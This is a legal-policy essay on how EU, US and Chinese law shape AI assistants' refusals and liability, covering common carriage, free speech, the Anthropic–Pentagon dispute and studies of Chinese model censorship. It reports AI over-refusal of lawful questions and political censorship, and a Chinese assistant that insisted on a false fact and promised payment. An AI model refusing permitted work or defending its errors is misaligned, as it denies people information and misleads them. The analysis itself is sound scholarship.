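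The risk duties reward a developer for reducing errors across all its users, including errors nobody has reported. They also weaken the incentive that American defamation law can create to avoid testing, because a designated company in the EU has to test and cannot gain an advantage over its competitors by staying ignorant. The duties apply only above the threshold, so a developer with 40 million European users can still choose to test very little. Verfassungsblog cites estimates of $150 million and of €260 million a year for a large platform's compliance costs, which explains why lawmakers spared smaller companies.

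A company that reports on its own risks may learn to improve its scores instead of its service. Refusals are a particular concern because they contain no false statements, so a test that counts only harmful answers can treat them as successes. The Act discourages unnecessary refusals by including freedom of expression and information among the rights at risk, but its early enforcement gives companies more reason to worry about allowing too much than about refusing too much. Temu's fine concerned illegal products, and X's €120 million fine in December 2025 concerned its archive of advertisements, among other breaches.

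Outside researchers could help correct the balance. Under Article 40, researchers approved by the authorities can request data from a designated company to study systemic risks and the measures against them. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews reduce media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. Others could ask OpenAI for data on how often ChatGPT declines lawful questions about politicians, and whether the rate rose after a court ruling or a new safety measure.

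None of this evidence about ChatGPT exists yet. Companies publish their assessments only after the audit, so the public may not see OpenAI's first one until 2028. Even if an assessment found far too many refusals, an individual user would not be entitled to an answer. The Act requires a company choosing its safeguards to consider what information users would lose, but the company may still decline any particular question.

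## Common carriage: a duty to answer every lawful request

A telephone company may not cut off a call because it dislikes the conversation. It is a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone on equal terms. In return, the law largely frees it from liability for what it carries. Some American politicians and scholars want to put similar duties on large online platforms. The idea also appeals to people whose AI assistants have refused lawful questions. For AI, common carriage could mean giving business customers equal access to a model, answering every lawful request, or keeping political favouritism out of the answers. Some of these duties are much closer than others to what telephone companies do.

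### What carriers owed and what they received

New York's telegraph law of 1848 required companies to send messages in the order they arrived, although newspapers could arrange priority for news of general interest. The federal Communications Act of 1934 is vaguer and bans only "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination. According to *Uncommon Carriage* (Reid, 2024), a customer alleging such discrimination must show that the company provided someone else with a similar service on different terms. The company can still argue that it had a good reason for the difference.

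Carriers' protection from liability was never complete. In the case of the Buffalo bishop, New York's highest court protected the telephone company even after a manager had heard the defamatory recording. In *O'Brien v. Western Union* (1940), a federal appeals court found that telegraph companies had an implied duty to transmit defamatory messages. But Reid cites other courts that held companies liable for knowingly transmitting defamatory or otherwise illegal messages. Telegraph companies handled messages one at a time, so they could often learn what a message said.

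Carriers could also refuse service for some purposes. Courts widely allowed telephone companies to cut off illegal gambling operations, and federal law required them to do so once the police had notified them. One court considered it unreasonable to refuse a customer for bad character, but reasonable to refuse to let a customer use the line for crime.

There are two good reasons for the exchange. A company that can't choose which messages it carries can't avoid the defamatory ones, so it would be unfair to make it pay for them. The injured person can also sue the sender. An assistant's developer has a weaker claim to immunity on both counts, because it can make false answers rarer, and an accusation the assistant invents has no other author to sue.

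### Was there ever one law of carriage?

Reid, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that common carriage was never a coherent body of law. He asks separately which businesses are carriers, what rules they must follow, and what the First Amendment allows, and finds that the answers varied by industry and period.

To decide whether a business is a common carrier, judges have considered whether it affects the public interest, belongs to the transport or communications industry, offers its services to everyone, or has market power. None of these tests works well. Almost any large business affects the public interest. A few companies dominate eyeglass and candy sales, but nobody treats them as carriers, while transport firms with many competitors have often been carriers. In practice, legislatures have mostly named the industries they wanted to regulate and written separate rules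 for each.

An AI developer would pass some of these tests and fail others. It offers its assistant to the public, for example, but the assistant doesn't connect one person with another. Reid's argument suggests that classifying the developer as a common carrier would settle very little. A legislature that wants assistants to answer more questions would still have to decide which questions they must answer and how good the answers must be.

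Reid also criticises the idea that online services already owe the public something in return for Section 230. Adam Candeub, whose work Texas and Florida used to defend their social media laws, describes the statute as a carriage-type deal in which the platforms received immunity and gave nothing back. Reid replies that narrowing the immunity would not oblige anyone to carry anything, and that the government can't avoid the First Amendment by describing a duty as part of a deal. If Section 230 doesn't cover AI-generated answers, Congress would have to create a new immunity for them before it could ask AI companies for anything in exchange.

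### Equal access for business customers

The proposal closest to ordinary common carriage concerns companies that build products on someone else's model. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes that developers who sell access to their models treat similarly situated customers alike in price, speed, access and quality.

Their main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, also competed with Windsurf's. Some frustrated users left Windsurf, and OpenAI never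 completed the purchase.

Ramzanali and Rajan's rule might not have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, charging it more or slowing its service, though they say it would have. Their sample bill, modelled on the Communications Act, prohibits only "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination. Anthropic could argue that a company about to join its main rival is in a different situation from its other customers. It also said at the time that it was reserving capacity for lasting partnerships, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was a good reason or an excuse.

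Telephone regulation shows how difficult it can be to tell whether a company is protecting its system or keeping out a competitor. In the 1950s AT&T persuaded the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that the Hush-A-Phone, a rubber cup that kept a caller's voice from carrying across the room, harmed the telephone system. An appeals court reversed the decision. The Vanderbilt bill has exceptions for foreign adversaries, illegal activity and security incidents, and a developer could similarly use the security exception to keep out a competitor.

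The case for regulation depends partly on how much power developers have over their customers. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI's share had been about half at the end of 2023, so the market leader can change quickly. But they argue that even a short period of dominance can ruin a startup that depends on one model.

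Equal access would have little effect on what assistants refuse. A developer could decline dangerous chemistry questions and still comply, as long as it declined them from every customer. A regulator could enforce the rule by comparing prices, response times and contracts, without judging the answers. The sample bill gives developers no immunity in return, and they have little claim to it, because the bill leaves them free to decide what their models will say.

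### Lawful requests and neutral answers

A duty to answer every lawful request would protect the person asking as well as the business customer. The nearest precedent is the FCC's 2015 network neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful content. It is usually clear whether a page has loaded, but Reid shows that such a rule would be much harder to apply to a search engine, where a result far down the list is technically available but few people will see it.

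A duty to answer is especially hard to enforce on AI assistants, because an assistant can respond without telling the user much. Suppose a user asks how a particular poison affects the body, and the assistant gives two vague sentences and a helpline number. If that counts as an answer, developers can easily evade the duty. Otherwise, a regulator has to decide how much detail each question deserves.

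A ban on favouring viewpoints would also require the government to define a neutral answer. If someone asks whether abortion should be legal, the assistant could list arguments on each side, but it would have to choose which arguments to include, which to put first, and whether to mention that one depends on a disputed factual claim. Declining to discuss abortion at all would treat both sides equally, so a developer subject only to a neutrality rule would have a reason to make its assistant refuse political questions.

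American broadcasters once had a duty of this kind. Under the Fairness Doctrine, the FCC expected them to cover all sides of controversial public issues. Reid writes that many broadcasters did not know how to apply it. Under a later, more specific rule, a station that aired an attack on someone's character had to send that person a script, tape or summary within a week and offer them a chance to reply. This rule was easier to follow because it required a procedure instead of a balanced result. An assistant's developer could hardly do the same, since it usually doesn't know when a private answer contains such an attack.

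In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, showed what enforcement might look like when he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots that had ranked Donald Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that this might be a deceptive business practice. If his complaint had succeeded, the safest course for the companies would have been to stop ranking presidents, since any ranking puts someone last.

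An early version of HB 149, the AI law Texas enacted in 2025, would have prohibited political viewpoint discrimination by AI systems, but the legislature removed that provision before passing the bill. As of early December 2026, no state appears to have enacted a general rule against viewpoint discrimination in an assistant's answers.

### Texas's HB 20 and *Moody v. NetChoice*

The main constitutional test of such rules concerned social media. In 2021 Texas enacted HB 20, which prohibits large platforms from censoring users because of their viewpoint. Censorship under the law includes removing a post, showing it to fewer people, or denying its author advertising revenue. Florida passed a law that mainly protected political candidates and news organisations. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law, while the Eleventh Circuit blocked most of Florida's.

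Neither law was written for assistants. According to Reid, HB 20 covers services that let users create accounts and communicate with each other. An assistant that only answers its user seems to fall outside that definition, although one built into a social network might not.

The Supreme Court decided both cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. It set aside both appeals court rulings because neither court had examined everything the laws covered, such as private messages and payment services as well as news feeds. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds on Facebook and YouTube. She reasoned that a platform that decides what to include, leave out or put first is making its own expressive product, much as a newspaper does. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives, but Kagan wrote that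 a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

That reasoning is a serious obstacle to a viewpoint rule for assistants, because a rule that required balanced answers would have the same purpose. It is less clear how *Moody* would apply to a rule that only limited refusals. Kagan expressly left aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and do not apply the platform's own content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett imagined a platform that used an AI tool to remove hateful posts and relied on it to identify them. She doubted whether a person would then have made an expressive choice.

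### Are answers the developer's speech?

A developer can challenge a duty to answer as compelled speech if its training choices are protected editorial judgment. In *Garcia*, the judge was not prepared to decide at an early stage whether a chatbot's output is speech.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment probably protects AI output. The developer may have speech rights, for example when it trains a model to avoid racist answers because it objects to racism. They put more weight on the rights of users, who have a right to receive information and often use assistants to write things they will publish as their own. The Supreme Court recognised a right to receive information in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made Americans request communist propaganda from abroad before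 the post office would deliver it. The Court did not have to rely on the foreign senders' own rights.

Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model generates text. A person who speaks communicates an idea, but a developer builds a model that can produce almost any idea, including contradictory ones. If one user asks for an essay in favour of gun control and another asks for one against it, the assistant writes both, and readers can't learn the developer's opinion from either.

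Both sides have a point, and the answer may depend on which of the developer's choices a law affects. Salib's argument is persuasive for an ordinary essay written on request. It is weaker for a deliberate policy, such as a rule against praising terrorism, because a developer that writes such a policy, trains the model to follow it and publishes it has made a choice that resembles an editor's. The developer has made no such choice when the model invents a crime, or when a flaw in training leads it to refuse a harmless question.

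The users' rights that Volokh, Lemley and Henderson emphasise would help developers challenge some laws but not others. Users could object if a state banned assistants from discussing abortion, because they would lose information. A law requiring assistants to answer more questions would give users more information, so a developer could not easily rely on their rights to challenge it and would need to assert its own. Users would have a better objection to a neutrality rule, because it would let the government shape the answers they receive.

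### A speaker in one case and a conduit in another

Critics say a company contradicts itself when it claims editorial rights to challenge a carriage law and then, when sued, claims that the content belongs to others. The Third Circuit relied on a version of this criticism in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about the "Blackout Challenge".

The best reply is that a social network can call the feed its own expression and each post the user's without contradiction, because the two claims concern different things. A bookshop expresses something by choosing its stock, but that doesn't make it the author of each book. Congress also wrote Section 230 to protect services that moderate.

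This reply is less useful to an AI developer, whose assistant composes the sentence. If the developer argues that its training choices make the sentence its protected expression, it comes close to admitting that it is the speaker. It could instead argue that its expression is the policy behind the model, and that a false accusation is a failure to carry out that policy. That position is consistent, but it leads towards liability for careless design and gives the developer no claim to a conduit's immunity.

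A developer could accept being treated as a speaker, as newspapers are. Newspapers have strong First Amendment rights and are still liable for defamation, subject to the fault rules in *Sullivan* and *Gertz*. But a developer could not easily defend claiming both a newspaper's freedom to choose its words and a telephone company's freedom from responsibility for them.

### "Woke AI" and federal purchasing

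Two federal measures come close to the duties described here, but both concern what the government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and serve as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor may have to pay the cost of removing the model.

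The order shows how hard it is to define neutrality, because its only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. It also directs officials to let vendors comply by disclosing things such as the model's instructions and specifications, which is much easier than proving that every answer is neutral. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market, so a developer can keep its model as it is and give up the federal sale. But a company that doesn't want to maintain a separate federal version may change the model for everyone.

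### The Defense Department and "any lawful use"

The other measure is a contract term that closely resembles a duty to serve. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth demanded on February 24 that Anthropic drop those limits, and it refused on February 26. On March 3 he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI and xAI had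 accepted the department's terms.

The government had acted under two statutes, and the courts reached different results. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a ban on all business between defence contractors and Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and calls the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". On August 27 Judge Rita Lin set that designation aside. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). But when she temporarily blocked the designation in March, she had said that the government could stop using Anthropic's products, according to DW.

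The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department on September 25 under a broader 2018 procurement law, which covers the risk that someone may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The court also rejected the free speech claim. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

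The majority's reasoning could extend beyond contract terms. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to disable Claude. The court answered that the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using an old one forever. On that view, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain military tasks might create a supply chain risk even if it does so openly and for ethical reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deceptive sabotage. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

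Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system. This is a fair reason for the military to choose a different vendor, but a weaker one for stopping contractors from using Claude in non-military work, as the designation before Judge Lin did. CCIA, a technology trade association, criticises the appeals ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

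Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The court does not appear to have published a decision on the request by early December.

The dispute is about purchasing and does not make Anthropic a common carrier. A carriage law would require a developer to serve the public, whereas the "any lawful use" term is one customer's condition for buying. Anthropic can still refuse the same uses to everyone else. But refusing had worse consequences than a lost sale, and a government that can impose such consequences may get much of what a carriage law would give it without passing one.

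### What a duty to serve would change

Under a duty to answer lawful requests, a developer could refuse only requests it could not legally fulfil. This would end some pointless refusals, such as declining to say what Richard Nixon was accused of. It would also require the developer to judge the legality of each request within seconds. Telephone companies had an easier task, because they could wait for the police to tell them that a customer was running a gambling business.

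Under American law, whether a request is lawful to answer often depends on what the user intends. Teaching someone to make a bomb is a federal crime if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans to use it for one. An assistant usually has only the question. Unless the user reveals a plan, answering a request for dangerous instructions may be lawful, and a strict duty to answer lawful requests would then require it.

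The duty would reach many other requests that developers now have good reason to decline. An adult in despair might ask about methods of suicide. Someone with scientific training might ask for help with a technique that could make a virus more dangerous. A user might want messages designed to isolate a partner from friends, or a persuasive argument for starving oneself. In the dispute over HB 20, the advocacy group TechFreedom said platforms could have to carry posts that glorify terrorism or encourage teenage anorexia (Reid). An assistant would have to write such material, whereas a platform would only have to leave it up.

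Legality is a poor guide to danger, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100,000 people ask an assistant for detailed instructions on making a poison, and 100 of them want to hurt someone. If each of those 100 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding only because of the answer, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. If an attack kills one person, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths, and people might reasonably disagree about whether the other 99,900 users' interest in the details justifies it. If the question is about a pathogen and an attack kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. Both requests could be lawful. A developer that is free to refuse can explain how the pathogen spreads and withhold the laboratory steps, but a strict duty to answer lawful requests might prohibit that compromise.

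Developers would probably respond by letting users set safety controls instead of building them into the model. An adult could choose whether the assistant avoids violent stories, adds medical warnings or declines to discuss self-harm, much as a telephone customer can block certain numbers. This would suit people who find current assistants patronising, but it would work badly for someone whose judgment is impaired in a crisis. It also can't protect third parties, since a person planning to harm someone else would switch the control off.

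Developers would also have less reason to teach a model which lawful subjects are distasteful, and more reason to teach it to follow instructions. But they could not remove value judgments from training altogether, because the people who rate answers would still have to decide which explanation is clearer, which source is more reliable and which facts matter. A model without that training would not be neutral either, because its answer to a question would reproduce whatever attitudes were most common in its training text for questions worded that way.

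The duty would conflict with other parts of liability law unless legislators changed those too. The parents in *Raine* say that OpenAI should have stopped certain conversations, but a duty to serve might forbid that if the user were an adult. Giving developers a carrier's full immunity would remove the conflict, but people whom an assistant falsely accused would have nobody to sue. A more sensible law would protect developers from claims over what users did with accurate answers that the law required, but keep developers liable for false statements and for encouraging someone to do harm.

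A legislature could also impose a lighter duty, requiring developers to publish what their assistants refuse and to follow those rules. Users could then compare assistants before choosing one, and researchers could test whether refusals matched the stated policy. The Vanderbilt bill would make developers publish their policies on denying service, and Florida's social media law required platforms to apply their standards consistently. The lighter duty may be easier to defend in court. The Eleventh Circuit let most of Florida's disclosure requirements stand while blocking its limits on moderation, although the Supreme Court later set aside that judgment along with the one on Texas's law. Disclosure would not give users a right to an answer, but developers could still withhold the laboratory steps.

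## China: the provider answers for content as its producer

China expects an AI assistant to answer ordinary questions, much as common-carrier law would, but doesn't give the company behind it a carrier's protection from liability. The company is responsible to the state for whatever the assistant writes. Before launch, it must also test whether the assistant answers questions the state forbids or refuses questions the state allows. Anyone the assistant injures has to rely on a separate body of law, and in the leading case the court considered only whether the company had been careless.

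### The Interim Measures

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 9, in the translation by the Library of Congress (2023), gives a service provider "responsibility as a producer" of online content. Earlier Chinese rules used "producer" for the people and organisations that make posts and videos, and gave platforms separate duties. An AI provider therefore can't defend itself by saying that it only runs the platform. Under Article 9, a court doesn't have to infer from the wording of an answer that the text is the provider's own, as the Munich court did with Google's AI Overview.

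Article 4 forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image, among other things. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities.

The final text is milder than the April 2023 draft. According to the Library of Congress, the government dropped a clause that would have made providers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data's sources, and another that would have required them to collect users' real identities.

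Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before they open to the public. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to the think tank CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The CAC can fine a company or shut it down, and it also intervenes after launch. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) quotes the CAC's report on a 2025 campaign. In it, the regulator credits the developer Baichuan with abandoning "questionable data sources" and other companies with blocking political content more accurately.

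### A test with two ways to fail

TC260, a government standards committee, set numerical requirements for these duties in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025, English translation). Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which they all have to meet.

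The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from subversion to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to other people (including defamation), and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

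An assistant that refused everything would do very well on that measure, so the standard adds two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The provider draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

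Suppose a provider blocks every question that contains "Tiananmen" or any of many similar terms. The filter blocks questions about the killings of 1989, but it also blocks a tourist's question about how old the Tiananmen gate is. The provider then tries a narrower filter, and finally retrains the model to tell such questions apart.

| Version | Refused, of 300 it should refuse | Refused, of 300 it should answer | Result |
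|---|---|---|---|
| Broad filter | 294 (98%) | 27 (9%) | Fails by refusing too much |
| Narrow filter | 273 (91%) | 9 (3%) | Fails by answering too much |
| Retrained model | 288 (96%) | 12 (4%) | Passes both |

Under the 5% limit, refusals have consequences that they usually lack, so the provider has a reason to pay for the retraining. Still, something like the broad filter seems to exist. DeepSeek refused when Pan and Xu asked it for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

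The limit is weaker than it looks, though, because TC260 let providers write the questions and run the assessment themselves, as long as three responsible managers signed the report. A provider could write 500 questions that its model is supposed to answer and include only 20 about heroic martyrs, the minimum. The model could refuse all 20 and still have a refusal rate of 4%. A model can also meet the limit by reciting the official position, because the rule doesn't require frank answers.

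It is unclear how strictly the authorities apply these figures. The two refusal rates were in the main text in 2024, but the 2025 standard moves them to an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text still tells providers to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal content. The translation's editors at Georgetown University doubt that the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard.

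### What researchers have measured

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States, usually 100 times each. They based the questions on Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media. Asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

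The models differed in accuracy as well as in how often they refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers omitted or misstated everything essential, against 6% to 10% for the American models in that comparison. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Errors like this are harder for users to notice than refusals.

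*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for omissions by comparing DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords. Reasoning is often longer than the answer, so the keyword counts probably exaggerate the suppression.

Because a high refusal rate might only reflect a cautious model, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared requests that differed only in their place names. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set them in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86.1% of the English requests about China, 24.0% of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about the invented place. Kimi, for example,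 gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same request with Chinese place names.

The same models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 53.7% even of requests to organise in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media had similarly found that censors tolerated much criticism but suppressed collective action. The models tolerated less criticism than those censors, refusing 42% of requests that only criticised the government. Three of the four models could nearly always tell criticism from organising when asked to classify the requests, so confusion does not explain the extra refusals. They look like collateral censorship, although Liu and colleagues could not rule out other causes.

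The models refused less bluntly in Chinese. They deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese, for example by pointing users to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A limit on refusals would encourage such replies, but nobody has shown that the limit caused them.

### Law or training data

Censors remove material from the text that Chinese models learn from, so the models might fail on political questions without being instructed to. To test this, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. All the models refused somewhat less in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages, which suggests that training data wasn't the main cause. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that weaker technology wasn't the main cause either. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in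 the study released before the Interim Measures, refused least. The law could explain this, but so could ChatGLM's academic origins, and one model isn't enough to tell which.

Some refusals occur because a model lacks information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese politicians than about others, but its count of refusals included some answers stating that the model had no information about the person. A lack of information can't explain Kimi's response about the petition, because Kimi plainly had the information needed to organise one.

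American models complicate the legal explanation, because Chinese regulation does not directly bind most of the companies that make them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports tests that gave ten commercial models, most of them American, the same political prompts about ten countries. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers ran the tests from Australia, and that American models sometimes behaved as if restrictive countries' speech laws applied there.

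The Chinese gap of 62 percentage points exceeds the American gap of 23 by 39 points, but that difference can't simply be attributed to Chinese law, because the two groups of models also differ in their training text, and the law itself shapes that text. Under the standard, providers are to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and to filter the rest. Chinese models as a group also weren't clearly more prone to refuse political requests in particular. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, the extra gap of 18.4 points was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they left out the two most permissive American models.

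The law is very probably a major cause of the models' refusals, since it requires them in specific terms and the models' behaviour closely matches those requirements. No study has reliably measured how much the law contributes. Researchers could estimate this better by comparing versions of one model that a company trained for China and for export.

### Downloaded models and hosted services

DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights, the internal numbers set during training. Running a model on a private computer bypasses the provider's filters but doesn't change what the model learned in training.

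According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters in DeepSeek's official app interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as Taiwan, but the R1 model itself also produces refusals and official positions. Independent groups have reduced both by training the model further on factual answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, found that the hosted version of Qwen3 Max returned error codes for some prompts, a sign that a filter had stopped them before they reached the model. It also notes that R1's restrictions carried over to smaller models trained on its output, which filters on DeepSeek's servers could not explain.

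*R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 had censored and sent them to V3, an older DeepSeek model, on Microsoft's servers. V3 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 12.9% of them and refused 0.5%. These results don't show that moving a model abroad reduces censorship, because V3 is a different model and the prompts were chosen because R1 had censored them. A proper test would send the same questions to the same version of a model hosted in China and abroad.

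### What injured people have to prove

In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a Chinese AI assistant about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it replied that the campus was real and promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions information, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, seeking 9,999 yuan.

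Liang lost in December 2025. The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot make a binding promise, and that the company had not made one through the assistant. More importantly for other cases, it classified the assistant as a service, not a product. Strict product liability therefore did not apply, even though the Interim Measures treat the provider as the "producer" of the content, and Liang had to prove fault under Article 1165 of the Civil Code. The court reasoned that providers can't sufficiently foresee or control each answer, and that strict liability might hold back the industry.

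The court then said that a provider must strictly screen for content the law prohibits, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. This provider had displayed warnings and used retrieval. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), it also benefited from having completed its government registration and assessment. Liang had no evidence that he had suffered any loss or that the answer had affected his application.

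In the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报's account of the case, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), Tsinghua University law professor Cheng Xiao explains how the provider's duties differ. The provider must ensure that its model does not generate expressly prohibited content, and is at fault as soon as it does. For accuracy, the provider must only make a reasonable effort. On this reading, prohibited content exposes a provider to a greater risk of liability than false content does.

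The ruling may not protect a provider whose assistant falsely calls someone a criminal. The court stressed that Liang claimed only financial loss and therefore had to show a breach of duty before the conduct counted as wrongful. It distinguished his claim from an injury to personality rights, which include reputation. Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, argues that courts should presume fault when a company that processes personal information generates false information about someone. The company would then have to prove that it had taken care, so the victim would not have to prove fault, as Mark Walters failed to do in Georgia.

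Copyright owners have done better. In the Guangzhou Internet Court's *SCLA v AI Company* (2024), the Chinese licensee of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, sued a website whose AI tool drew him on request. The company had only connected its site to another firm's model, but the court still treated it as the provider. The court found infringement because the pictures resembled the originals and the company was presumed to have had access to them, and it ordered the company to stop. It considered fault when deciding compensation. King & Wood Mallesons' *China’s First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* lists the failings the court found: no complaints channel, no warning to users about other people's rights, and no label on the pictures. The Interim Measures require providers to have all three, so the company's breach of those rules became evidence of carelessness in a private suit.

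According to Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?*, the company blocked the word "Ultraman" after the suit began, but users could still get the pictures by typing "Tiga", the name of one version of the character. The court wanted the filter to catch related prompts too. But it awarded only 10,000 yuan of the 300,000 claimed, and warned against overburdening a young industry.

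### Producer responsibility without the political rules

Much of this system would work in a country with free speech. A legislature could make a provider answer for its assistant's output, require it to correct the model when it finds unlawful content, and leave compensation to ordinary rules on fault. It could also adopt the double test with different questions, using one bank to check whether the assistant makes false accusations against private people and the other to check whether it answers questions about crimes that politicians really committed. An independent body would have to write the questions and count evasive answers as failures. None of the American or European rules described so far sets a numerical limit on unnecessary refusals.

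China's political rules create a risk that a provider can't remove by making its assistant more accurate. Accuracy reduces the risk of defamation, since a true statement about a politician's conviction, for example, is generally lawful. But a rule against harming the nation's image can forbid true statements as well as false ones. An accurate account of the events of 1989 can therefore still put the provider at risk, so the provider also has to train the assistant to withhold it.

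## From legal exposure to refusals, filters and training targets

China's government publishes numerical targets for refusals. Elsewhere, developers have to decide for themselves what a court ruling or a complaint means for their assistants, and they do most of this work in private. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that show some of it, and a few incidents show what companies do when they are in a hurry.

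### From a legal risk to an answer

If a developer worries that its assistant will falsely accuse a real person of a crime, its lawyers can start with the usage policy, the terms that users accept. The lawyers can use it to forbid smears and to tell users to check what the assistant writes. Such terms may help in court, as they did when Mark Walters sued OpenAI, but they don't change the model.

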